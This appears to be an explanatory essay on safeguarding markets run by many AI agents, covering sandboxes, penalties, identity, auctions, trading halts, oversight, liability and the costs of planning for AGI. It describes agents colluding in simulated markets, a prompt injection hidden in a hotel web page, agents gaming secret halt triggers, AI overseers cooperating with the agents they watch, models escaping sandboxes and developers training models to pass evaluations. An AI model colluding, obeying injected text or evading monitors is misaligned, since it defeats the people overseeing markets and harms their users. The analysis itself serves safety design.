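Public payments and widely held shares could protect people's incomes, but they wouldn't stop agents from colluding, failing together or setting off a crash. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection against such failures: the design of the market in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole market, and regulation from outside.

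They propose four layers because they expect each one to fail sometimes. If each layer missed one dangerous event in ten, and the misses were independent, only one event in 10,000 would get past all four. But the layers share some parts. For example, they all need reliable records of which agent did what, so a forged record could weaken every layer at once.

### Markets apart from the economy

Market design starts with separating the agents from the outside world. They would trade in a "sandbox", where they couldn't browse the open internet, move money between ordinary bank accounts or reach a power grid. They would get outside information through approved gateways, and a person would check their payments, messages and programs before these took effect outside. A crash among the agents would then do little harm to anyone else.

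A sealed market would be safe but nearly useless except for experiments, because people want agents that can book hotels and pay invoices. Any connection that lets agents do this could also let a failure spread outside the market, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. Requiring human approval for outside actions reduces this risk but slows the agents down. Suppose 10,000 agents each request one outside action an hour, and each check takes two minutes. The market then needs about 333 reviewers on duty at all times. If software approves 99% of the requests, four reviewers are enough, but they never see the requests it wrongly approves. Once agents can pay outsiders directly, they are taking part in the ordinary economy.

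Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest partly separating the agents' market from the ordinary economy by giving agents their own currency. Owners could exchange it for ordinary money, but only under rules such as a daily limit. A limit would stop a panic among agents from draining ordinary bank accounts within minutes, but it wouldn't protect a firm that had counted its agents' currency as savings. No single company or government can keep the market separate, because every firm that connects its agents to the outside opens it a little further. The researchers expect a largely open market to emerge by default.

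### Charges and penalties

A market can also charge agents for the harm they do to others. An agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, so the database could charge more for redundant entries. A small fee on messages would discourage agents from flooding one another with offers. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that negotiates a purchase in 20 messages pays two cents, while one that sends a million pays $1,000. The fee would also burden honest agents that need to send many messages.

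Charges could also keep firms from dropping safeguards. In the earlier example of two lenders, neither could gain more than 3 by dropping human reviews, so a charge of more than 3 for lending without them would make keeping them the better choice, whatever the competitor did. A safety certificate would have the same effect if customers paid enough extra to certified lenders. In either case, someone has to check that the reviewers actually assess applications before approving them.

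Some evidence suggests that penalties work better than instructions. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which two language models acted as firms and chose how much of several products to make. Such firms can collude by dividing the products between them. The researchers ran the market 90 times without rules against collusion, 90 times with a written ban in the models' instructions, and 90 times with enforcement. In the enforced runs, a program checked the public results for signs of collusion and applied penalties from a published list, which also explained how a firm could regain good standing.

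Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules and in 5.6% of those with enforcement. The written ban brought no reliable improvement. The enforcement result is encouraging, but real markets have more firms and much messier evidence. The researchers also judged success by market structure, the same kind of evidence that triggered the penalties. More capable agents might learn to collude in ways that neither the program nor the researchers measured.

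### Identity and reputation

Penalties don't work if nobody can find the offender. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore give every agent a permanent identifier linked to its owner's verified legal identity. The agent would sign each order with a secret number, its private key, and anyone could check the signature with a matching public key. If the agent created other agents, the same owner would be responsible for them. The system fails if someone steals the key, or if the registered owner is a company with no assets.

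Hadfield and Koh point out that human identity is partly a legal invention. The Chinese state of Qin imposed surnames in the fourth century BC so it could tax people. Companies today must register before they can sue or be sued, but AI agents have no equivalent system of legal identity yet.

It's also hard to say what counts as one agent, because an owner can copy, retrain or delete an agent. *How to Count AIs*, a 2026 paper on liability for AI agents, distinguishes "thin" identity, which links an agent to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out an agent with stable goals so that the law can hold the agent itself accountable. The paper argues that thin identity will solve only a small share of the problems. But thin identity is much more practical for now, since an owner can change an agent's goals by rewriting a few lines of instructions.

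An agent with a lasting identity can build a reputation. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a scheme in which a marketplace signs a digital certificate stating that a seller has completed its past sales. The seller's agent shows the certificate to a new buyer's agent, which checks the signature. The buyer still has to trust the marketplace. Hadfield and Koh ask whether a broken contract should stay on an agent's record forever. Long records deter cheating, but they may also steer most business to a few established agents and leave newcomers no chance to prove themselves.

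In the 25-agent market that Liu and colleagues built, agents that had paid their contractors more fully tended to end up richer (a correlation of 0.44), but buyers still underpaid for 14% of adequate work. When the researchers told agents which family of models their trading partners belonged to, trade between families fell sharply, and the expected improvement in the quality of work did not appear. Some kinds of transparency may therefore do more harm than good.

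A new agent has no reputation to lose, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that it should leave a deposit before it takes on risky work. It would lose the deposit if an independent AI overseer decided that it had been malicious or negligent. Suppose an agent could gain $500 by cheating and the overseer catches 80% of cheats. To deter cheating, the deposit must exceed $625, because 80% of $625 is $500. If the overseer catches only 10%, the deposit must exceed $5,000. A large company could afford that for each of a thousand agents, but a small one might not be able to.

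### Auctions for scarce resources

Agents will also compete for resources such as computing time. If they bid with ordinary money, rich people's agents will get most of it. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes instead giving every user the same amount of a special currency for their agents to bid with, an idea based on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The outcome passes Dworkin's fairness test if no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

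The auction can direct resources to the people who value them most only if the bids reflect how much users value them. When winners pay their own bids, an agent has an incentive to bid less than the resource is worth to its user. A second-price auction, a standard design in economics, removes this incentive. Agents submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

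Suppose an hour of computing is worth 10 to agent A, 7 to B and 4 to C. If they all bid these amounts, A wins, pays 7 and gains 3. The table shows what happens if A makes a different bid, or if a rival bids 11.

| A's bid | A's gain if the highest rival bid is 7 | A's gain if the highest rival bid is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 (loses the auction) | 0 (loses the auction) |
| 8 | 3 | 0 (loses the auction) |
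| 10 | 3 | 0 (loses the auction) |
| 12 | 3 | −1 (wins, but pays too much) |

A's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If A bids less than 10, it may miss a bargain, and if it bids more, it may win at a loss. Bidding 10 is never worse than any other bid, whatever the rivals do. More capable agents would therefore gain less from bidding cleverly. They regain that advantage when there are many auctions, because an agent that spends its currency today can't use it tomorrow and so must choose when to bid.

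Collusion defeats the design. If B agrees to stay out, A pays only C's bid of 4 and gains 6 instead of 3. A can then give B 1 and still be better off, while the seller loses 3. B has no reason to break the agreement, because it would have to outbid A and pay 10 for something worth 7. The agreement would be less stable if winners paid their own bids, because A would bid just over 4 to profit from it, and B could then bid 5, win and gain 2. So the rule that encourages honest bids also helps sustain a cartel. The seller could limit its loss to 1 by setting a minimum price of 6, but it would sell nothing if no bidder valued the hour at 6 or more.

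Equal budgets also give people a reason to invent identities. If 100 people receive 100 credits each and one of them registers nine fake people, that person controls 1,000 of 10,900 credits, or about 9% instead of 1%. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that users prove they are unique humans, for example with an iris scan or by having verified people vouch for them. They also concede that an auction leaves out anyone who has no agent or doesn't want one to take part.

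### Trading halts

The market would also need circuit breakers, which are automatic rules for slowing or stopping trade. A sudden rise in transactions might trigger one, or a group of agents buying up most of the computing power. The rules could first raise fees or limit how often certain agents may act, then pause all but essential activity until someone had explained the problem. Stock exchanges already use halts, and one helped to end the flash crash of 2010, so this proposal has more evidence behind it than most of the plan.

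Agents that know the trigger may stay just below it, or rush to sell before trading stops. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore keep the exact triggers secret. The penalties could still be public, just as the penalties for tax evasion are public but the methods for choosing whom to audit are not. A halt must also reach work that agents have delegated. If an agent has hired three others, stopping it leaves the others running unless the market keeps track of them.

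### Safety of each agent

In the second layer, agents would have to meet minimum standards before they could trade. They would have to resist manipulation, stop when an authorised person told them to, and keep a record of their decisions that an auditor could follow. Developers already work on all of this, but a market makes it harder because agents may profit from deceiving one another.

A hotel's website might contain hidden text saying that the user has already approved the most expensive room. An agent that reads the page might treat this as an instruction. Training can make the mistake less likely, but Tomašev and colleagues consider it more robust to limit what a deceived agent can do. In a system called CaMeL, a separate program controls where information may flow, so text from a website can't cause an action that the security rules forbid. This protects only against dangers that the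 people who wrote the rules foresaw.

A good test result in one setting may not predict how a system will perform in another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine in the company's offices. It lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to staff who asked. A later version, with better tools and a second AI agent as "CEO", did much better in those offices. But at the headquarters of The Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

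Giving each agent good instructions can't replace good market rules either. Liu and colleagues told some of their agents to be honest or collaborative, but this didn't consistently reduce payment problems.

### Monitoring and oversight

Monitoring, the third layer, would look for dangers that can't be found by checking agents one at a time, such as collusion or a sudden jump in what a group of agents can do together. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a three-level system in which automated overseers flag suspicious trades as they happen, other automated systems can freeze the accounts and collect evidence, and human experts decide the hardest cases.

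The evidence may be hard to assemble. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when agents pass work to one another, no single record may show everything that happened. Agents also tend to assume that requests from other agents are authorized. A payment agent might send $5,000 because a booking agent asked it to, even though the user never approved the purchase. The market could require the user's signed approval to accompany the request, but this would be tedious for small purchases. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that privacy law may also prevent companies from pooling their records.

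AI overseers may share the weaknesses of the agents they supervise, or cooperate with them. Using models from different developers only partly solves this. Human experts are more independent but much slower, and a capable group of agents might overwhelm them with cases or mislead them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that researchers don't yet know how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones.

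### Liability and insurance

Regulation is the fourth layer, and one of its hardest problems is deciding who pays when several agents contribute to one harm. Suppose one firm's agent supplies a slightly outdated price, a second firm's agent makes a forecast from it, and a third firm's agent trades on the forecast. Together they cause a $900,000 loss, although none of their actions would have been harmful alone. A victim who must prove that one owner was careless may get nothing.

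Hadfield and Koh consider making a registered person or company legally responsible for everything an agent does. This is simple, but courts rarely hold people responsible for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Owners who tell an agent to "go make $1 million" may not know what it will do. The law could instead treat the agent as a legal person, as it treats a company. The agent would then need assets of its own that a court could seize, and an owner could limit the damages a court could collect by giving the agent very few.

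Tomašev and colleagues suggest holding the whole group of agents responsible, much as the law holds a company liable for what its employees do together. In the example, the three firms would together owe the victim $900,000 and could agree by contract how to split it. Each would then have a reason to check its partners. But a careful firm might have to pay for harm caused by a careless one, and agents that choose subcontractors while they work could make firms partners without the firms' knowledge.

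Insurance could guarantee that victims get paid. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that owners bear full liability at first and that insurance and agents' own deposits take over more of it as the market matures. Insurers could charge more for dangerous agents and refuse to cover the most dangerous, which would keep those agents out of any market that required insurance. But insurers would need to be able to price the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists correlated failures among large populations of agents as a separate type of loss, and past claims may be of little use in estimating how large such a loss could be. Insurers could limit their exposure by capping the payment for any single event, but victims of a large crash would then bear the losses above the cap.

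### Contracts, courts and licences

Agents will also need contracts they can enforce. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which learning programs cooperated better when they could write formal contracts with one another. Human contracts always leave gaps, which people fill with shared ideas of what is reasonable, but agents may not share such ideas.

A contract written as software can release payment automatically when an agent completes a task. This is easy if the task is to deliver a file by noon, but much harder if it is to write a good legal summary, because someone has to judge the quality. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI judges to do this, but results from Liu and colleagues suggest caution. The buyers in their study recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but for work of poor to middling quality, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. An independent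 judge might do better, since the buyers had a financial reason to find fault.

Hadfield and Koh expect that agents will also need digital courts to settle disputes, and perhaps licences for fields such as law and finance. Regulators can judge a car's safety by testing the finished product, but for an advanced AI model they may also need to know about its training, which developers keep secret. Hadfield and Koh think governments will need access to this information, but warn that companies might manipulate what they share, as banks have tended to game financial stress tests.

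Most of these designs are untested. Researchers have tried penalties, reputation and contracts in small simulations, and stock exchanges have long experience with halts. Separate agent markets, group liability and three-level oversight are still proposals, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures need further development. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends supervised pilots, such as managing a university campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles. Such pilots could expose faulty rules before they do much harm, but would be less useful for predicting the behavior of agents with strong reasons to escape supervision.

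### What the law covers in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act applies to agents, but it mostly treats them one at a time. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that although most agents count as AI systems under the Act, most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as safety components and systems used in education or justice. These duties usually wouldn't apply to a shopping agent. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Separate rules already cover the developers of general-purpose models.

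The Act assumes companies can divide responsibility among themselves in advance, which is hard when an agent finds its own subcontractors. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the Act requires providers to manage risks but doesn't specify how to assess a chain of agents from several providers when some of the agents joined after the original assessment. It finds no current EU instrument that classifies the risks of such combined systems.

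American state laws on frontier AI also concentrate on developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That could include an attack by many copies of one company's model, but it wouldn't normally include cartel prices or a market crash caused by ordinary agents from several firms. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also places its duties on the developers of the most advanced models.

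Competition law comes closer to the problem. Since January 2026, California has explicitly banned firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. But the ban probably doesn't cover two agents that keep prices high without an agreement.

### Leaks, large firms and outside trade

Sandboxes may fail to contain AI systems. OpenAI's models got out of closed environments in both July and September 2026, although the company controlled those environments and had strong reasons to secure them. A market with thousands of participating firms would have many more security gaps, and some firms would profit from leaving them unfixed.

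The rules might also entrench large firms. If certifying an agent costs $200,000, a company whose copies of the agent do 100 million tasks pays a fifth of a cent per task, while a company whose copies do 100,000 tasks pays $2 per task. Tomašev and colleagues want lighter reporting duties for small developers and limits on how much computing power one group can control. Lighter duties reduce small developers' costs but leave gaps in reporting, which matter because a small firm's agents can cause a large failure if many others depend on them.

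Whoever runs the directory of identities could exclude competitors or protect friends. Tomašev and colleagues call this the risk of capture, and they also worry that a powerful group of agents might take control of the directory. Dividing the work among several independent bodies would make capture harder but would slow decisions in an emergency.

Agents can also trade outside the supervised market. Suppose its fees and checks add $20 to a $1,000 deal. Outside it, a stranger might cheat 5% of the time, for an average loss of $50, so most agents would choose supervision. Two agents that know each other well might face only a 1% risk, for an average loss of $10, and would save money by leaving. Agents that want to fix prices have an even stronger reason to leave, so supervisors might see mostly honest trade. Governments could ban deals with unregistered agents, as *Virtual Agent Economies*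 suggests, and require banks to block the payments. This would stop many ordinary firms, but agents could still exchange favours, data or computing time without using a bank.

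## Is the planning worth its cost if AGI never arrives?

Governments and firms would have to pay for identity registers, monitoring and trading halts before anyone knew whether AGI would arrive. Suppose preparation costs C, avoids a loss L if AGI arrives, and brings a benefit B in either case. If the probability of AGI is p, preparation is worth its cost when

pL + B > C.

Suppose preparation costs 1 (C) and would prevent a loss of 20 (L) if AGI arrives. If preparation has no other benefit, it is worthwhile when the probability of AGI (p) is above 5%. If it also brings a benefit of 0.6, for example by exposing cartels among today's pricing programs, the expected benefit from AGI planning has to cover only the remaining 0.4 of the cost, and the threshold falls to 2%.

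Preparation can also do harm, since rules written too early might drive small firms out of business or ban useful products. If this harm equals 1 when AGI does not arrive, and B is 0, the condition becomes 20p > 1 + (1 − p), so p must exceed about 9.5%.

| Loss avoided (L) | Threshold with no other benefit | Threshold with a benefit of 0.6 | Threshold with no benefit and harm of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
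| 5 | 20% | 8% | 33% |
| 20 | 5% | 2% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.4% | 2% |

These numbers are illustrative, and L is the hardest to estimate. Nobody has seen an economy run largely by AGI systems, so there are no past losses to average. L includes only the loss that preparation would prevent. If an unprepared country would lose 20 and a plan prevented a quarter of that, L would be 5.

A measure helps only if AGI arrives after it is ready and before it is out of date, so p is lower than the chance that AGI ever arrives. The expert forecasts discussed earlier imply a chance of about 40% that AGI arrives by 2050, which is above every threshold in the table. But if L were only 2, the threshold for a measure with no other benefit would be 50%, so 40% would not be enough.

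### The asymmetry argument

A common argument for preparing early is that preparing too little is far worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues describe both cases. If AI transformed the economy in the early 2030s and nobody had prepared, dangerous systems might go into use without safeguards, and governments might improvise bad rules. If the transformation came in 2050 instead, a country that had prepared in the 2020s would have paid for test laboratories and trained staff earlier than necessary, but it could use them in the meantime.

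However, money spent on a speculative future can't go to present problems. Early rules may also favour large companies, obstruct open-weight models and stop people from using AI to defend themselves, for instance against hackers. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the products that companies never built. The asymmetry argument also sets no clear limit on spending, since people can defend almost any increase by mentioning a catastrophe.

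Sarma and colleagues respond by separating measures that are useful in every scenario from those that make sense only if AGI comes early, such as strict safety requirements for the next few years, or only if it comes late, such as a wait-and-see approach to jobs. Technical experts in government, independent testing and forums for international coordination are useful whether AI transforms the economy in 2030, in 2050 or by a method nobody has thought of yet. This is a sensible way to sort policies, because a measure whose B is close to C can be justified with hardly any confidence in a forecast. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and to keep its long-term options open.

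But some measures help in one future and do harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of open-weight models in *AI as Normal Technology*. Promoting these models limits the power of a few large companies, which is valuable if AI remains an ordinary technology, but it might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would cautiously promote open models for now and be ready to change course. Changing course would be hard, though, because developers can't recall published models.

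### Waiting for better evidence

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, that the evidence probably won't arrive in time to make waiting the best policy. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away. He expects the uncertainty to last until the change is already under way, when governments will have time only for blunt, hurried responses.

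Ord recommends that governments hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be going further and betting on early arrival. By 2035 the leading companies, the technology and the political order may all be different, so a plan tailored to 2026 could be useless. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by writing rules about who owns an agent and what it may spend, since those rules would still apply if something else replaced language models.

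*Radical Optionality* argues for building government capacity now while keeping options open. It assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that assumption. Those sceptics need a reason to plan that doesn't depend on how likely AGI is.

### Six measures for economies of many agents

The table sorts six of the measures described earlier by when it makes sense to adopt them. The figures in the triggers are suggestions, and governments would need better data to set them well.

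| Measure | When to adopt it | Observable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Signed identities that link each agent to a legal owner | Now | None needed |
| Compulsory reports of incidents involving several agents | Now | None needed |
| Trading halts in markets where agents do business | Design now, adopt on a trigger | Agents place more than a fifth of a market's orders for three months |
| Deposits and shared liability for groups of agents | Design now, adopt on a trigger | In one year, victims fail to recover three losses of over $1 million caused by several owners' agents |
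| A public dividend from compute | Design now, adopt on a trigger | Labour's share of national income falls by five percentage points within five years |
| A sealed market where people approve every outside action | Only with AGI | None before agents can do most cognitive work |

Agent identities are already useful, because a customer cheated by an agent needs to know whom to sue. Incident reports would have helped this year. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that Europe's reporting duty has important limits, and that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face may go unreported unless regulators interpret the law in light of its purpose. It also mentions a May 2026 incident at RubyGems and a June breach of an Australian government health portal that both came to light later.

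Trading halts would help little in a market with few agents and would inconvenience its human customers. Once agents do much of the trading, a crash may take only minutes, so the rules for halts have to be ready beforehand. Deposits and shared liability would burden small firms and careful owners, which is a good reason not to require them until ordinary lawsuits have visibly failed.

Governments can wait for evidence from the labour market before paying a public dividend, but they need to design it beforehand. Sarma and colleagues think economic policy should respond to observed job losses, wages and productivity, but point out that governments need years to pass laws and build systems for benefits and retraining. If AI replaced office workers quickly, a government that began this work only then would leave them without help when they most needed it. Labour's share of income could also fall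 for other reasons, so officials would have to check whether AI was responsible.

A sealed market with human approval might be worth building only if the agents could do most cognitive work and a failure among them could stop much of the economy. But building one would take more than a few weeks, so small pilots make sense before agents reach that point if they also teach people how to supervise ordinary agents.

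### Making triggers work

Thresholds are common in law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, for example, that American businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from some record-keeping duties. AI companies have also made conditional promises, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments". A company might promise, for instance, to strengthen security and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

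Two releases in April 2026 show why it helps to write down the condition for acting beforehand. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 crossed OpenAI's existing threshold for cyber abilities, so OpenAI added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on a cybersecurity test where GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10. But Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered none of its written commitments, and it gave partners access first by its own choice.

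A trigger also has to measure the right thing. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that laws with compute thresholds count the compute used to train a model but not to run it. A million copies of a modest model could dominate a market without crossing any of these thresholds. Measures of ability are better but incomplete. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that two equally capable models may need different release rules if, for example, people can already get a close substitute for one of them. For agents in a market, shares of orders and unpaid losses are more direct evidence of a problem than a test score.

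Companies may try to avoid triggering a review. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests linking reviews to capabilities, uses or patterns of incidents, but warns that developers could train their models to pass the evaluations. Companies could also relabel an agent's orders as human ones, though this would be harder if agents had to sign their actions.

Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that would automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that researchers expected to remain difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. But they suggest that planners should revise their assumptions after certain events, such as AI completing several-week software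 projects on its own or the automation of more than half of AI research.

Their warning is persuasive, but a trigger with no consequences is easy to ignore. A law could require the government, once the trigger is met, to adopt the prepared measure within 90 days or publish its reasons for refusing. This would let officials correct a badly chosen threshold without letting them ignore the trigger in silence.

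### Does planning distract from present harms?

A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. This objection is reasonable because legislators have limited time, and a parliament debating AGI may postpone a law on deepfakes.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people that tested part of this claim. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophic stories made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who read these stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point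 scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the next experiment.

That is good evidence against a strong distraction effect on public opinion, at least from a few headlines. It doesn't show whether officials or charities move money away from present problems, and years of alarming coverage might have a larger effect. The conflict is smallest for measures that also reduce present harms, which is another reason to start with identities and incident reports.

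### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

The formula can also justify absurd spending. If C is 1, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a loss of two million is enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed thief gets Pascal's wallet by promising him an enormous reward that he almost certainly can't deliver.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He accepts that tiny probabilities cause trouble in general, but says experts' estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these estimates have no sound basis. Insurers can count past car accidents and poker players can calculate their odds, but nobody can do either for AI, and forecasters' numbers often differ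 by orders of magnitude. We may not even know whether a policy would raise or lower the risk, since restrictions meant to prevent a catastrophe could make one more likely.

Price gives a good reason to investigate a severe risk, but not to spend without limit on reducing it. The case for planning for many agents doesn't depend on an enormous loss, because a loss of 20 times the cost already gives a threshold of 5%. This loss, L, must be an average over all the ways AGI might turn out. If one AGI future in ten led to a preventable loss of 200 times the cost and the others led to none, L would be 20 times the cost. A planner could also cap L at 100 times the cost, so that an imagined catastrophe alone couldn't justify a measure.

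### Forecasts that serve the forecasters

AI companies benefit when people believe AGI is near. The *Nature* editorial, which Price quotes and criticises, said that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulation. An essay in Undark adds that companies give up much less by warning about a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the immediate harms of their products.

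Sarma and colleagues give some reasons for suspicion. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Optimistic forecasts can also help bring about what they predict by attracting money and talent. Gordon Moore said this about his own prediction for computer chips, which became a target that companies were afraid to miss. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

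A company's interest is a good reason to discount the dates it predicts for AGI, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The argument for preparation also doesn't depend on those dates. If the 40% implied by the independent expert survey were four times too high, the correct figure would be 10%, which is still above the 5% threshold and barely above the 9.5% threshold for rules that do harm. The companies' interests matter more when governments choose among measures. Expensive certificates could protect large developers from small competitors, while liability for the harm agents cause would cost them money.

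### If AGI is impossible

For someone certain that AGI is impossible, p is 0 and a measure is worthwhile only if B exceeds C. Identities, incident reports and enforcement against pricing programs that keep prices high probably pass this test. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical of catastrophic forecasts, list early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers among the policies that would help however AI develops. Their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that governments have been reluctant to invest in this sort of resilience. A review in Jotwell says that their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

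They also object on principle to restricting people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection would apply to an early ban justified only by the prospect of AGI. Restrictions triggered by orders or unpaid losses largely avoid it, because a sceptic can see the problem without believing that AGI is coming. If agents place a fifth of the orders in a market, that market may need trading halts even if none of the agents is close to general intelligence.

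The same sceptic can reasonably refuse to pay for a sealed market, or for any design work that would be useful only with AGI. But the earlier arguments for impossibility depend partly on predictions about what scientists will never do, so a careful defender should set p a little above zero. With L at 20, someone who is 97% sure that AGI will never arrive should reject a measure with no present benefit, because 3% is below the 5% threshold. The same person should accept a measure with a present benefit of 0.6, which lowers the threshold to 2%.
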